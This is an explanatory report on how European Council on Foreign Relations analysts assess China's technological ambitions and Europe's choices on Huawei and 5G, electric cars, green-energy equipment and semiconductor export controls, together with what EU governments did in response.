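# The European Council on Foreign Relations on US–China technology rivalry and Europe's position

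## What is ECFR, and how do its analysts see China's technological ambitions?

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) is a think tank that studies European foreign and security policy and campaigns for European governments to conduct more of it together. It has no connection with the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Several of its analysts write about China as a technological power and about what Europe should do while the United States presses it to take sides. They base their advice on the view that the Chinese state shields its industries at home until they can beat foreign rivals abroad, and that it wants other countries to depend on China more than China depends on them.

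### The organisation and its analysts

Fifty founding members, including serving and former heads of government, launched ECFR in October 2007. It now has more than 90 staff, offices in seven capitals from Madrid to Warsaw, a presence in Brussels and an outpost in Washington. The founding group has grown into a large Council that, by ECFR's count, includes 30 foreign ministers, 19 heads of state and government, 14 European commissioners and 46 business leaders. The count evidently includes people who have left those posts. The Council's co-chairs are Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister; Lykke Friis, a former Danish minister; and Norbert Röttgen, a member of the German parliament.

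ECFR describes these members as goodwill ambassadors for its ideas, and they help its papers reach governments. So do the national offices, whose job is to build networks among officials and journalists in each capital. Analysts also testify before parliaments, and some have worked inside the European Commission, the EU's executive. All this gives ECFR access, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on what they hear.

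ECFR's *Our funding* lists 29 public bodies, 27 foundations and 13 companies as donors. The public bodies include the European Commission and the foreign ministries of Germany, France, Italy and Poland, so ECFR takes money from governments it advises. The companies include Nokia, which competes with the Chinese firm Huawei to equip phone networks, and Mercedes-Benz, which has a lot to lose in China. Their interests conflict, but the list gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell how much either matters. The income of ECFR's UK-registered charity rose from £5.00m in 2020 to £7.37m in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history ECFR*.

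ECFR "does not take collective positions", according to a notice in its paper *Pivoting in plain sight*, so the views in each paper are those of the people who wrote it.

Janka Oertel is ECFR's most frequent author on China and technology. She led its Asia programme for almost six years, until late 2025, and now runs a three-year project there on competitiveness and clean technology. Her 2023 book *Ende der China-Illusion* ("End of the China illusion") is about what ECFR calls the West's biggest misconceptions about China. In a related article for ECFR, she judged that the German government had by then shed most of its illusions, and that the remaining question was how it would carry out its new approach.

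Andrew Small now directs the Asia programme. According to ECFR, he previously served in 2023 and 2024 as the first China fellow at IDEA, an advisory hub that reports to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Tobias Gehrke, who came from the Egmont Institute in Brussels, covers geoeconomics, the use of trade, investment and supply as instruments of power. Julian Ringhof, an engineer by training and former visiting expert in the Commission's digital department, wrote on technology, including chip export controls, before leaving ECFR.

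### Partner, competitor, rival

These analysts use the EU's own terms for China. In March 2019 the EU described China as a partner for cooperation and negotiation, a competitor for technological leadership, and a "systemic rival" that offers the world a different way of governing. People usually shorten this to "partner, competitor and systemic rival". The formula let every government stress the part it liked. *Europe needs a China strategy*, from the Centre for European Reform (CER), another think tank, argues that rivalry has since moved to the core of the relationship.

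Decoupling means cutting economic and technological ties with a country broadly. De-risking, which the EU later adopted as its policy, means keeping most trade with a country while reducing dangerous dependencies on it and leaks of sensitive technology to it. For example, a government that keeps importing Chinese T-shirts but insists on a second source of magnets is de-risking. The policy applies in principle to any dominant supplier, but Byford Tsang notes in *Don't look down* (2026), an ECFR brief on clean technology, that "single source" has become almost interchangeable with "China", which accounted for 28% of world manufacturing in 2023.

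EU institutions control only part of Europe's policy on China. The Commission runs trade policy for the whole EU and can propose tariffs on Chinese cars, which member governments then vote on. Member states remain responsible for national security, so each has decided for itself whether Huawei may equip its phone networks. The *Brussels Economic Security Review* (2026) expects some governments to resist instructions in areas they regard as national security, and to accept risks that others find excessive if doing so keeps cheap or advanced technology available.

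EU countries also differ in their exposure to China. Tsang compares five of them and finds Germany and, to a lesser extent, Denmark torn between worry about dependence on China and fear of retaliation. German companies made roughly 60% of all EU direct investment in China from 2022 to 2024. France, Italy and Poland have less at stake there and support tariffs more readily.

### How a closed market builds an exporter

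*Home advantage* (Kratz and Oertel, 2021) argues that Chinese firms gain scale from a "protected home market advantage". (Agatha Kratz works at Rhodium Group, a research firm.) The Chinese state keeps foreign companies out of a sector, either by law or by less open means such as slow permits and state buyers who prefer local suppliers. Local firms then have one of the world's largest markets mostly to themselves. They earn more than they would against foreign competition, put the profits into research and bigger factories, and test their products on home customers. Their unit costs fall as volume rises, so when they expand abroad they can undercut competitors that had no chance to reach the same volume.

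On this account, the distortion arises because the Chinese market is both large and closed, and it appears only in industries where costs fall steeply with scale. State subsidies and cheap credit add to it. Size alone does no harm, because foreign firms would share its benefits if the market were open.

Solar panels are their starkest example. China has officially welcomed foreign solar firms since 2011, yet domestic manufacturers supply almost 100% of the market because state buyers favour them. By 2019 that market held about a third of the world's installed panels. Chinese factories were typically four times the size of American ones, which let them run their machines for longer and spread the cost over more panels. Chinese firms paid about 10% less than foreign rivals for most materials and, on average, half as much for production equipment. World panel prices fell by 80% between 2008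 and 2013, and many American and European makers went out of business. China's share of solar cell production rose from 33% to 76% in the decade to 2019, when Europe's share was 0.2%.

The solar case shows very well what scale can do, but it shows less clearly how much of that scale came from closing China's home market. Prices collapsed between 2008 and 2013, when, as Kratz and Oertel acknowledge, consumer subsidies in countries such as Germany were driving up demand. The figures for the size of China's own market date from 2019.

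The train industry fits the theory better. CRRC, China's main train maker, holds 86% of its home market and charges 10–30% less than its competitors abroad. Guaranteed orders at home gave Huawei a similar advantage.

In 2021, Kratz and Oertel listed cars among the industries where foreign brands still dominated in China despite the barriers. In ECFR's *Electric shock* (May 2025), Jakub Jakóbowski and Oertel report that foreign carmakers' share of the Chinese market fell from 53% in 2020 to 33% by mid-2024. They attribute this less to market barriers than to a technological jump. Beijing began subsidising electric and hybrid vehicles in 2009, while German firms stayed with the combustion engine.

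### Self-reliance at home, dependence abroad

In *Fighting Spirit*, a paper for the Dahrendorf Programme at St Antony's College, Oxford, Oertel (2025) argues that the Chinese leadership learned from American tariffs and export controls since Donald Trump's first term that interdependence makes the regime safe only if it is lopsided in China's favour. In her view, Beijing therefore set out to reduce its dependence on other countries and increase theirs on China, as well as to sell more. By her account, the goods that China must still import, often from a single source, have shrunk to a short list that includes aircraft parts, semiconductors and specialist optical and laser equipment. Over the past six years, the EU's dependence on Chinese imports has grown despite talk of de-risking.

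A decade ago, Beijing launched Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy that openly aimed for dominance in clean-energy equipment, electric vehicles and batteries. Tsang thinks China has largely achieved those goals. The blueprint for the five-year plan that starts in 2026 calls for the state to buy a larger share of "self-developed" products and for "autonomous and controllable" supply chains.

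China keeps only a weak separation between civilian and military technology. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion aims to move technology, people and money between commercial firms and the armed forces. If it works as intended, a laser or a research partnership that Europe provides for civilian purposes may end up improving a weapon. Oertel does not use the term "military-civil fusion" in *Fighting Spirit*, but she urges Europeans to stop advanced technology from leaking to China and strengthening its military. Her evidence concerns Russia more than China's own forces. She writes that Chinese backing has enormously increased Russia's ability to fight in Ukraine, so what China can build now directly affects European security.

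Oertel also thinks Beijing is competing over ideas. *The Idea of China* (2024), which she wrote with Alicja Bachulska and ECFR's director, Mark Leonard, examines Chinese thinking about global order, artificial intelligence and demographic change. In presenting the book, ECFR suggests that ideas could be China's next big export. Drawing on her chapter about progress, Oertel says the Communist Party tells a story that runs from ancient wisdom to modernity and ends with China leading in development, green technology and AI. In that story, AI helps to prove that the Chinese system works. She imagines a Europe that has given up competing and gradually buys more Chinese technology, starting with driving software in cars and moving on to hospital management, diagnostic tools, data storage and smart cities. She thinks this becomes more likely if Europeans come to distrust American technology as much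 as Chinese technology and have nothing of their own that sells.

### The second China shock

Overcapacity makes these ambitions an immediate problem. After China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, its cheap consumer goods displaced factory jobs, above all in the United States, in what economists call the first "China shock". Germany benefited because China needed German machines and cars. Jakóbowski and Oertel argue that in the second shock, China exports advanced goods that compete directly with Germany's core industries and their Czech, Slovak and Polish suppliers.

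They expected China's capacity for electric and hybrid cars to reach 25 million a year by the end of 2025, against domestic demand of 15 million. Germany, Japan and the United States together make about 22 million cars of all kinds. The same brief cites a forecast of 16.5 million sales for the year, which would leave about 1.5 million of these vehicles for foreign buyers. The ten-million gap between capacity and domestic demand therefore reflects pressure to export more than actual exports. That pressure has proved real. According to CER's *China shock 2.0* (2026), analysts had expected China to export 10 million cars a year, of all types, by the end of the decade, but it was already exporting at that rate in the last quarter of 2025.

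American tariffs redirect some Chinese exports to Europe. According to Federation of German Industries figures cited by Oertel, Chinese exports to the United States fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2025 and those to Europe rose by roughly 10%, while German exports to China fell by almost 15%.

Tsang looks at clean technology, where Chinese wind turbines cost at least 30% less than European ones, giving governments that want to build wind farms quickly a strong reason to buy them. European manufacturers are also losing sales in the United States, where EU exports of batteries, electric vehicles and chargers fell from €1.5bn in September 2024 to €200m in September 2025. Tsang also cites 104,000 jobs lost in the car sector over 2024 and 2025, but does not separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of weak demand or the move away from combustion engines.

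Some parties on the European left answer that a fast energy transition needs cheap Chinese equipment. The objection is serious because the savings would come sooner than any harm from dependence. Tsang replies that voters will turn against a transition that seems to close local factories, and points out that even La France Insoumise, a left-wing French party otherwise friendly to Beijing, wants 100% tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

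### What changed in Oertel's advice

In 2021 Kratz and Oertel wanted the EU to make fuller use of its existing trade-defence and procurement rules and to press China to open its market. They warned against blaming China for all of Europe's competitive troubles, and against copying China by reserving the European market for European firms. They thought public support for industry should be temporary and limited to the most strategic sectors.

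By November 2025 Oertel had concluded that the European and Chinese economies no longer complemented each other. She called the challenge "existential" and asked Europeans to embrace "full-scale competition". That would mean export restrictions on advanced technology, closer scrutiny of joint research, and the complete exclusion of Chinese companies from wind energy, grid technology, electric vehicles, telecoms equipment, certain medical devices and some machinery. The United States had been an obvious partner in 2021, but by 2025 Europe faced "dual coercion" from Washington and Beijing. Oertel still hoped for pragmatic cooperation with the Americans.

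The exclusion list comes close to what the earlier paper advised against, but Oertel would still admit non-Chinese firms from around the world, which should preserve some competition. She does not estimate the policy's cost, and Tsang's figure for wind turbines suggests it would be expensive in some sectors. Both papers recommend removing the barriers that still divide the EU's single market, which the EU can do without approval from Beijing or Washington.

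### How strong is China?

Oertel herself raises the obvious objection that China's economy is in poor shape. The property sector is crumbling, provincial debts are very high, many young people are out of work, and outside estimates put growth in 2024 nearer 2% than the official 5%. At market exchange rates, the EU's economy was still slightly larger than China's, at $19.4 trillion to $18.7 trillion, though China's is considerably bigger when adjusted for domestic prices. She describes Beijing's strategy as a gamble that everyone else will keep buying Chinese goods, and its confidence as partly a bluff.

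In a 2026 paper for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Tim Rühlig writes that exports could supply more than half of China's growth that year, and that Europe takes slightly under 15% of them. That share makes access to the European market valuable to Beijing, though most of China's exports go elsewhere.

China's fragility does not mean Europe can relax, because weak demand at home is the reason so many Chinese goods go abroad, which helps cause the second China shock. The EUISS (2026), the EU's own foreign policy research institute, considers a fragile China unlikely to behave more mildly and urges the EU to use its leverage while it can. The Martens Centre's *Made in China* (2026), from the think tank of Europe's centre-right parties, expects China's dependencies on Europe to be almost gone within a decade. This is compatible with Rühlig's figures if what China buys is separated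 from what it sells, since China needs European technology less each year but, for now, needs European customers more.

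## What did ECFR's analysts advise on Huawei and 5G, and what did governments do?

Phone networks were Europe's first large test of how to treat a Chinese supplier whose products were cheap, good and already installed. Until late 2018, most Europeans knew Huawei only as one smartphone brand among many, according to *5G and the US–China Tech Rivalry* (2019) from SWP, a Berlin research institute. Then Washington began pressing its allies to keep Huawei and its state-owned competitor ZTE out of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. At ECFR, Janka Oertel argued that the decision depended on whether Europeans could trust companies that operate under the Chinese state. EU governments largely accepted this principle but have been much slower to act on it, and in December 2026 they were still negotiating a law that would require them to do so.

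### Why the supplier matters

A mobile network has a core and a radio access network. The core is software in data centres. It checks who each subscriber is, routes calls and data, and tracks where phones are. The radio access network consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the core, and a large country has tens of thousands of them. Anyone who controls the core can watch or stop almost everything, whereas a single base station serves a small area. But operators manage their base stations centrally, so a bad command or a faulty update can disable a whole region at once.

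The supplier sends software updates long after delivery, and its engineers may log in remotely to fix faults. Operators typically keep radio equipment for eight to ten years. Early 5G also ran on top of existing 4G networks, and the two worked together most smoothly when the same manufacturer supplied both. An operator that had bought Huawei equipment for 4G therefore had a good reason to buy from Huawei again.

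Governments worry about espionage, sabotage and dependence, which call for different remedies. A spy with access to the network could copy traffic. Many apps now encrypt their content, but the spy could still collect records of who contacted whom and from where. A saboteur could degrade the network or shut it down, for instance during a crisis over Taiwan. Dependence can arise without any hostile act, because an operator that has bought most of its network from one company needs that company's parts and updates for years. If rival manufacturers have shrunk by then, the operator will have less choice when it next buys equipment.

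Technical testing helps with some of this. Britain went furthest, setting up a centre that examined Huawei's code from 2010 under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The inspectors could not fully confirm that the code they had read matched the code running in British networks. British officials blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them. Even a flawless inspection would cover only the version inspected, which the next update might change, and would not reduce dependence.

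The remaining question is whether to trust Huawei and the Chinese state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Huawei replies that no law obliges it to build back doors into its products, and that it would refuse to do so. Even if Huawei is sincere, there is still reason to worry, because a Chinese firm that defied a state order could not count on an independent court to protect it.

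Trusted suppliers don't guarantee a secure network, however. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into AT&T and Verizon, neither of which relied on Huawei. Excluding a supplier removes one way into a network, but it probably does more to reduce the risks of sabotage and dependence than to prevent espionage, because China has other ways to spy.

### Oertel's argument in 2019 and 2020

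Some of Oertel's writing on Huawei predates her time at ECFR. She wrote an October 2019 article on Germany's position while at the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank. Interviewers introduced her as an ECFR analyst in the German version of Green European Journal's *When it comes to China we need to think bigger*, which appeared that December.

Oertel's *The Chinese View of Strategic Competition with the United States* (2020), her June testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, mostly describes the problem. She said that Chinese companies often supplied more than half of Europe's existing 3G and 4G networks, and up to 100% in some member states. Operators competed fiercely and bought Chinese equipment because it was cheaper, thanks to subsidies and the protected home market that she and Kratz later analysed. American pressure had made European governments reconsider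 networks they had regarded as ordinary private infrastructure.

She worried more about how Europeans were making the decision. Beijing preferred to deal with governments one at a time, which let it exploit their differences and press each on its own dependence on China. Germany mattered most because it had Europe's largest telecoms market, a lot of Huawei equipment and a special relationship with Beijing. In Berlin, people who dealt with foreign policy, security and cyber issues disagreed with those who dealt with trade, and the split did not follow party lines. "Trustworthiness of the supplier" became the key phrase in the debate.

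A month later Oertel added a commercial argument in her chapter for *Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2020), edited by Carla Hobbs. In May 2020 Washington had tightened its restrictions on the chips Huawei could buy. Oertel argued that Huawei would therefore have to put its huge domestic market first, perhaps at the expense of foreign customers, which made relying on it an economic risk as well as a political one. Huawei proved more durable than this suggested. Six years later, its equipment is still common enough in Europe that operators complain loudly about the cost of removing it.

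### From the toolbox to Germany's deal

The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 is a non-binding set of security measures for 5G networks, which some ECFR analysts later took as a model for coordinating export controls. Governments are meant to assess each supplier's risk, restrict high-risk suppliers and keep them out of the most sensitive parts of the network, and ensure that operators do not depend on a single company. A supplier is high-risk if it is judged unsafe for critical networks, partly because a foreign state could compel it to act. The toolbox therefore allows for the political judgement that Oertel thought unavoidable, but it names no company and leaves every decision to national governments.

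Nearly all member states reported on their progress in spring 2020, but few had decided what to do about high-risk suppliers, Oertel wrote in the Hobbs collection. France, Sweden and Estonia had passed laws under which the authorities judged equipment case by case, with the security services involved. Denmark was taking a restrictive approach, and Romania, the Czech Republic, Italy and Poland had announced plans to exclude Chinese suppliers. Oertel called the result a "patchwork" and noted that there was still no concerted action across the EU.

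In June 2023 the Commission finally named Huawei and ZTE as posing materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, and said governments were justified in restricting or excluding them. By its count, only ten member states had imposed restrictions by then, more than three years after the toolbox was published.

Germany was slow to reduce its reliance on Chinese suppliers. In late 2022, after three years of debate about whether to trust them, the consultancy Strand Consult estimated that they had supplied 59% of the country's 5G radio equipment, compared with 57% for 4G. Removals since then have probably lowered the share.

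In July 2024 Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica's German subsidiary signed contracts with the German government to remove all Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace the two companies' critical management software in the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. They may keep the Chinese antennas and base stations. The deal should make a remote shutdown harder, because the management software controls the base stations, but it does much less to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further in November 2025, saying he would allow no Chinese components in Germany's future 6G network.

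### Where CSA2 stands

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, which would make restrictions on high-risk suppliers binding. Under the original proposal, the Commission could designate a foreign country as a source of cyber risk. The EU could then treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk and exclude them from essential infrastructure in sectors such as telecoms, energy and transport. Mobile operators would get 36 months to remove such suppliers' equipment.

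Governments have since softened both parts. In September they proposed a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites a document seen by Reuters. The time allowed would depend on the seriousness of the risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available. Around the end of November, they reportedly dropped the power to designate whole countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, relays this from Politico and adds that the EU could still ban individual companies or order the removal of their equipment. Assessments of each sector would still consider risks from foreign states, without singling out a country.

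None of this is law yet. The governments are amending their version of the text and must still agree a final one with the European Parliament, where the change already has critics. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, thinks refusing to name high-risk adversaries weakens the EU's influence.

For phone networks the change may matter little, since everyone knows which two companies are at issue. It matters more in markets with dozens of Chinese manufacturers, such as solar equipment or cars, where officials would have to build a case against each firm and start again when a new one appeared. It also fits poorly with Oertel's reasoning that the main danger comes from the state that can give a company orders, whichever company it is.

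### The bill for removal

Seventeen chief executives of European telecoms operators warned in September 2026 that the rules could cost their industry up to €40bn, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). That is about €90 for each of the EU's 450 million people. The figure is an upper estimate from companies that would have to pay and have good reason to seek a longer deadline or public money.

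Oertel had written in January 2024 that excluding Chinese suppliers had not raised consumer prices or delayed 5G in the countries that did it. The two claims are compatible, because choosing Ericsson instead of Huawei for a new network costs the difference between two bids, while replacing working equipment means paying for a second network before the first has worn out. Much of the cost therefore depends on timing. If CSA2 passed in 2027 and the 36 months started that year, the deadline would fall in 2030, when equipment bought in 2020 would be due for replacement anyway but base stations installed in 2025 would have years of life left. Adjusting the deadline for the equipment's age would cut the cost considerably, but it would also leave the risk in place for longer and favour operators that kept buying from Huawei after the Commission's warning in 2023.

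Operators also fear losing bargaining power. Without the Chinese companies, they would buy mainly from Ericsson and Nokia, with Samsung as a smaller alternative. Nokia, which funds ECFR, would gain from that. Oertel answers that Chinese firms have eliminated competition in other sectors, so keeping them as suppliers now could leave operators with fewer to choose from later. The history of the solar industry supports her argument, but it is less clear that the same would happen in telecoms, because Ericsson and Nokia survived more than a decade of competition with Huawei in Europe.

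Huawei argues that excluding suppliers because of their country of origin, without technical evidence against them, is discriminatory and breaks EU legal principles and WTO rules. The usual reply is that it makes no sense to wait for evidence when the fear is a shutdown in a future crisis, because the shutdown itself would be the first proof. This is a reasonable argument for precaution in critical networks, but it would also justify excluding almost any connected Chinese product, and ECFR's analysts soon had to decide how far to apply it.

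### Cars that report home

In ECFR's *Security Recall*, published in January 2024, Oertel extended the argument to Chinese electric cars, which she argues pose a security problem in many ways greater than 5G and harder to solve. A modern car carries cameras, microphones and sensors that record its passengers and surroundings, and the manufacturer can change its software remotely. She asks whether judges or police officers should drive Chinese models, and whether such cars should be allowed near military bases. China already restricts Teslas in similar places.

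Excluding Huawei had been politically easier than excluding Chinese electric cars would be. Governments dealt with only a few operators, European suppliers offered equipment that was at least as good, and consumers hardly noticed. Cars have millions of buyers, who care about price. Comparable European models cost about 20% more when Oertel wrote, and the Chinese ones were often better. Cheap electric cars also help cut emissions.

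She therefore wanted rules in place before the cars arrived in large numbers. She argued that the EU should slow imports by revising technical requirements and tightening the rules on how cars store and transfer data, while making it easier for trusted foreign manufacturers to sell in Europe. Manufacturers would have to prove that Chinese authorities cannot interfere with their data processing, instead of European regulators having to prove that interference had occurred.

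A Chinese carmaker probably could not pass the test. It could store its data in Europe and open its code to inspectors, but it cannot prove what it would do if Beijing gave it an order, and Oertel herself doubts that regulation can fully control a product that its vendor keeps updating. The test therefore amounts to a ban if applied strictly. A looser reading would reduce it to rules on data storage, which would limit spying but do little about the danger of a hostile update.

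The tariffs that the EU put on Chinese-made electric cars in October 2024 raise the cars' price but don't regulate their data. Europe has been running out of time to regulate the cars before they become widespread. Chinese carmakers sold about 810,000 vehicles in Europe in 2025, almost double the year before, and reached 6.1% of the market, according to *Smartphones on wheels* by the Warsaw think tank OSW.

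### Solar panels, inverters and wind turbines

In *Trust and trade-offs* (May 2024), ECFR's Lipke, Oertel and O'Sullivan extend the trust question to green technology as a whole, asking whether Europeans trust Chinese companies to form the backbone of their energy transition. They accept that Europe cannot maximise growth, security and the speed of emissions cuts all at once. They therefore advise political leaders to decide where the risks are greatest and how much dependence they can tolerate, look for partners elsewhere who can keep the market competitive, and be open with voters about the costs. This approach is more flexible than the test for cars because governments can accept some Chinese products and refuse others.

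The distinction between sabotage and dependence helps with that choice. A solar panel contains no updatable software, so the worst a supplier can do is stop selling new ones. The inverter, which converts the panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid, is often online, and someone who could switch off enough inverters at once could destabilise the grid. ECFR's *How China could crash Europe's energy grid* warns that Europe is on course to hand its grid to Chinese companies while China's cybersecurity rules keep Western connected inverters out. Under those rules, operators of critical infrastructure must submit sensitive products for review, and grid operators must give priority to "secure and trustworthy" technology. The Commission has been firmer on inverters than governments have been on CSA2. In September 2026 it refused to delay a phase-out of Chinese inverters, according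 to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026).

China applies its own version of the trust test to equipment that already works. ECFR's *Secure and controllable*, from October 2026, opens with a state-owned utility's June 2025 tender for new controllers on 67 wind turbines at Kangbao, in the northern province of Hebei. A controller is the computer that starts and stops a turbine and sets the angle of its blades. The utility wanted to replace the existing controllers because they came from Europe, though the turbines were neither broken nor out of date.

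Kangbao is one of many cases. OSW's *Designed out* examined 1,686 procurement documents from China's wind sector and found 293 tenders and similar notices that demanded Chinese technology in place of foreign technology. Of these, 251 concerned wind farms already in operation. The wind farms affected have a capacity of about 42.4 gigawatts, which is more than Spain's total wind capacity but less than a tenth of China's. Only 61 of the notices name the suppliers to be replaced, and they list 15 companies of EU origin, including Siemens and Vestas. The buyers cite supply risks, cybersecurity and the need to control critical infrastructure.

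A tender shows what a utility wants but does not prove that anyone has done the work. The number of notices rose from 49 in 2024 to 108 in 2025, but older ones often disappear from Chinese websites, which may exaggerate the increase. For the same reason, OSW treats its total as a minimum.

These findings weaken Beijing's case against CSA2. China's commerce ministry has threatened strong countermeasures if the EU adopts the proposal, arguing that it would abandon technological neutrality and harm trade. But Chinese state utilities abandon that neutrality themselves when they remove working European controllers. This does not show that Europe would be wise to copy China, however. Chinese utilities may be using security as a pretext for favouring local industry, and European companies can do the same.

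Vestas, the Danish turbine maker, has an obvious interest of this kind. Its chief executive, Henrik Andersen, wants the EU to consider barring critical energy infrastructure from using Chinese components that contain software, according to MarineLink's *Vestas CEO Calls For EU Crackdown on Chinese Software* (2026). He points out that energy assets built now will last 30 to 50 years, several times as long as a base station.

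Europe can still decide early whether to keep Chinese suppliers out of its wind farms, because they supplied only a small fraction of its new turbines in 2025. That year a German developer dropped the Chinese firm Ming Yang from a North Sea project, and in March 2026 Britain refused on security grounds to support the use of Ming Yang's turbines offshore. Excluding Chinese suppliers would mean paying more for new turbines, considerably more by Tsang's figures, but there would be very little installed equipment to remove.

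## What did ECFR propose on semiconductor export controls, and what came of it?

With advanced chips, Europe has to decide what it should refuse to sell to China, whereas with phone networks, cars and wind farms it has to decide what to buy. Europe is in a stronger position on chips because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. In 2023 two ECFR analysts proposed ways for the EU to make such decisions jointly, so that the Netherlands would not have to face Washington and Beijing alone. The EU has since lengthened its common list of controlled technology but still leaves the hardest decisions to individual governments. In late 2026 the Dutch were again trying to stop Washington from setting the rules for ASML.

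### The machines behind the chips

In lithography, chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, repeating this for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns, which fit more transistors onto a chip. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML makes EUV machines. It also dominates the market for advanced DUV machines, where its only rival is Nikon of Japan. This makes lithography a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that one country or firm controls and others cannot quickly replace.

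AI developers train large models on many thousands of advanced chips at once, so a country that can neither buy nor make them must use less computing power or spend much more. Armed forces can use the same chips to design weapons and analyse surveillance data. The chips inside weapons are often less advanced. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missiles rely heavily on Western semiconductors, but many of these are ordinary commercial parts that controls on the newest chips would not cover.

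In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It also claimed authority over foreign companies, which may need an American licence if their products contain American technology or were made with it. Washington had previously tried to stay about two generations ahead of China, relaxing its controls as technology aged, but the new rules were meant to freeze China's progress. ECFR's *Caught in the crossfire*, published soon afterwards, estimated that the rules affected less than 1% of chips traded worldwide, but warned that the share would grow as chips that were then advanced became ordinary. It called the EU "inexplicably passive" and urged governments to assess the risks together and agree on a position.

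American companies stood to lose Chinese customers to foreign competitors, so Washington pressed its allies to adopt similar export controls. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States, though none of the three governments would call it an agreement. In March the Dutch government announced that exports of some DUV machines would need a licence. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

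### Why one country's controls are not enough

ECFR's *The power of control* (May 2023), by Tobias Gehrke and Julian Ringhof, focuses on the Dutch decision. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 covers goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its common list mostly copies what international groups of exporting states have agreed, but Article 9 lets a government add items for reasons of "public security". The Netherlands cited public security and said it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses and weapons of mass destruction, prevent undesirable long-term strategic dependencies, and maintain Dutch technological leadership.

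The first aim is traditional, but the other two bring economic security, which means protecting an economy from coercion and from losing key technology, into a law about weapons. Gehrke and Ringhof welcomed this but wanted member states to define such aims together.

They gave Zeiss and Trumpf, the German companies that make the optics and lasers inside ASML's machines, as an example of what could otherwise go wrong. Dutch controls on a finished machine do not automatically cover German parts, so Chinese firms could try to buy the parts and build a competitor. The example is hypothetical and commercially unlikely, since ASML owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. But the same gap could exist in any supply chain that crosses a border within the EU. A controlled machine could also go to a buyer in another member state, whose government would then decide for itself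 whether to allow its export to China.

A government that acts alone also attracts retaliation. When Lithuania allowed a Taiwanese Representative Office to open in 2021, China cut off trade with it and threatened German carmakers that used Lithuanian parts. If China challenged the Dutch controls at the WTO, the Commission would have to defend them on behalf of the whole EU, including governments that had no say in them.

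### The option they chose

Gehrke and Ringhof set out three options. The EU could keep the 2021 regulation as it was, which would let governments act quickly but leave these gaps open. It could replace the regulation with one that named economic security as an aim and created an EU control list independent of international groups. They thought this was premature, since the existing law had taken almost five years to negotiate and governments were unlikely to give up more power so soon.

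ECFR preferred to keep the law and add a joint risk framework. Governments would agree on which dangers, including economic ones, justify a control. A country planning a new control would share its analysis, including the expected benefits and costs, and others could contribute before it decided. The framework would not be binding. It was modelled on the 5G toolbox, a discouraging precedent because most governments had been slow to act on it. Voluntary coordination is arguably riskier for export controls than for 5G, because a product can reach China through a single country that stays out.

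The EU adopted part of this option. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) reached much the same diagnosis as the ECFR brief. It cited the brief in a footnote, but on Russia's veto over international controls, not on the risk framework. By then the Netherlands, Spain and Lithuania had adopted national lists. Other member states could copy them under Article 10 of the regulation, but they did not have to disclose whether they had, and some lacked the domestic legal powers. Many planned to notify exporters individually instead of publishing a general rule. The Commission proposed a forum for senior officials and better coordination of national lists. An EU recommendation on coordination followed in April 2025, but it is not binding, and governments have not agreed on a definition of "public security" that includes the two economic aims.

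More than half of member states now apply controls beyond the common list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The EU could still adopt a new regulation. The Commission had planned to begin reviewing the current one early in 2025, but its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* did not close until October 2026.

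The Netherlands continued to set its own export controls. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older types of ASML machine without waiting for Dutch agreement. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for those machines, which returned the decision on each export to Dutch officials but kept the restriction the United States wanted. It extended the licensing requirement to some equipment for measuring and inspecting chips in April 2025.

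### Getting round Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum of 42 states that agrees by consensus which arms and dual-use items to control. As a member, Russia can block any addition. Even without a veto, listing a new technology can take about three years. Gehrke and Ringhof wanted to keep the forum because the EU's own list depends on it and leaving might alienate members such as India. They proposed a "Wassenaar interim arrangement", in which willing members would agree on a supplementary list. It would keep to the forum's existing aims, add no economic ones, and not single out any country.

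Nobody has set up a body of that name, but the EU has achieved much of its purpose by another route. The Commission can update the common list on its own only to reflect international commitments made by member states. In May 2025, according to the compliance news service ChemRadar, EU governments unanimously endorsed commitments to control items that Wassenaar had not listed. That gave the Commission its legal basis, and in September it added quantum computers, advanced computing circuits and chipmaking equipment, including lithography and etching tools. The changes took effect in November 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes these items as the first on the list without prior agreement in an international group.

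This is closer to what the brief proposed than anything else the EU has done on export controls, though ECFR was hardly alone in wanting a way round Russia. It is also stronger than the proposal in one respect, because the common list binds all 27 member states, while the interim list would have depended on national action. The common list makes it harder to export a listed machine through a country that has no control of its own. But national authorities still grant the licences, so two governments can reach different decisions about similar exports. And because only EU members made the commitments, they do not bring in India or other non-EU members.

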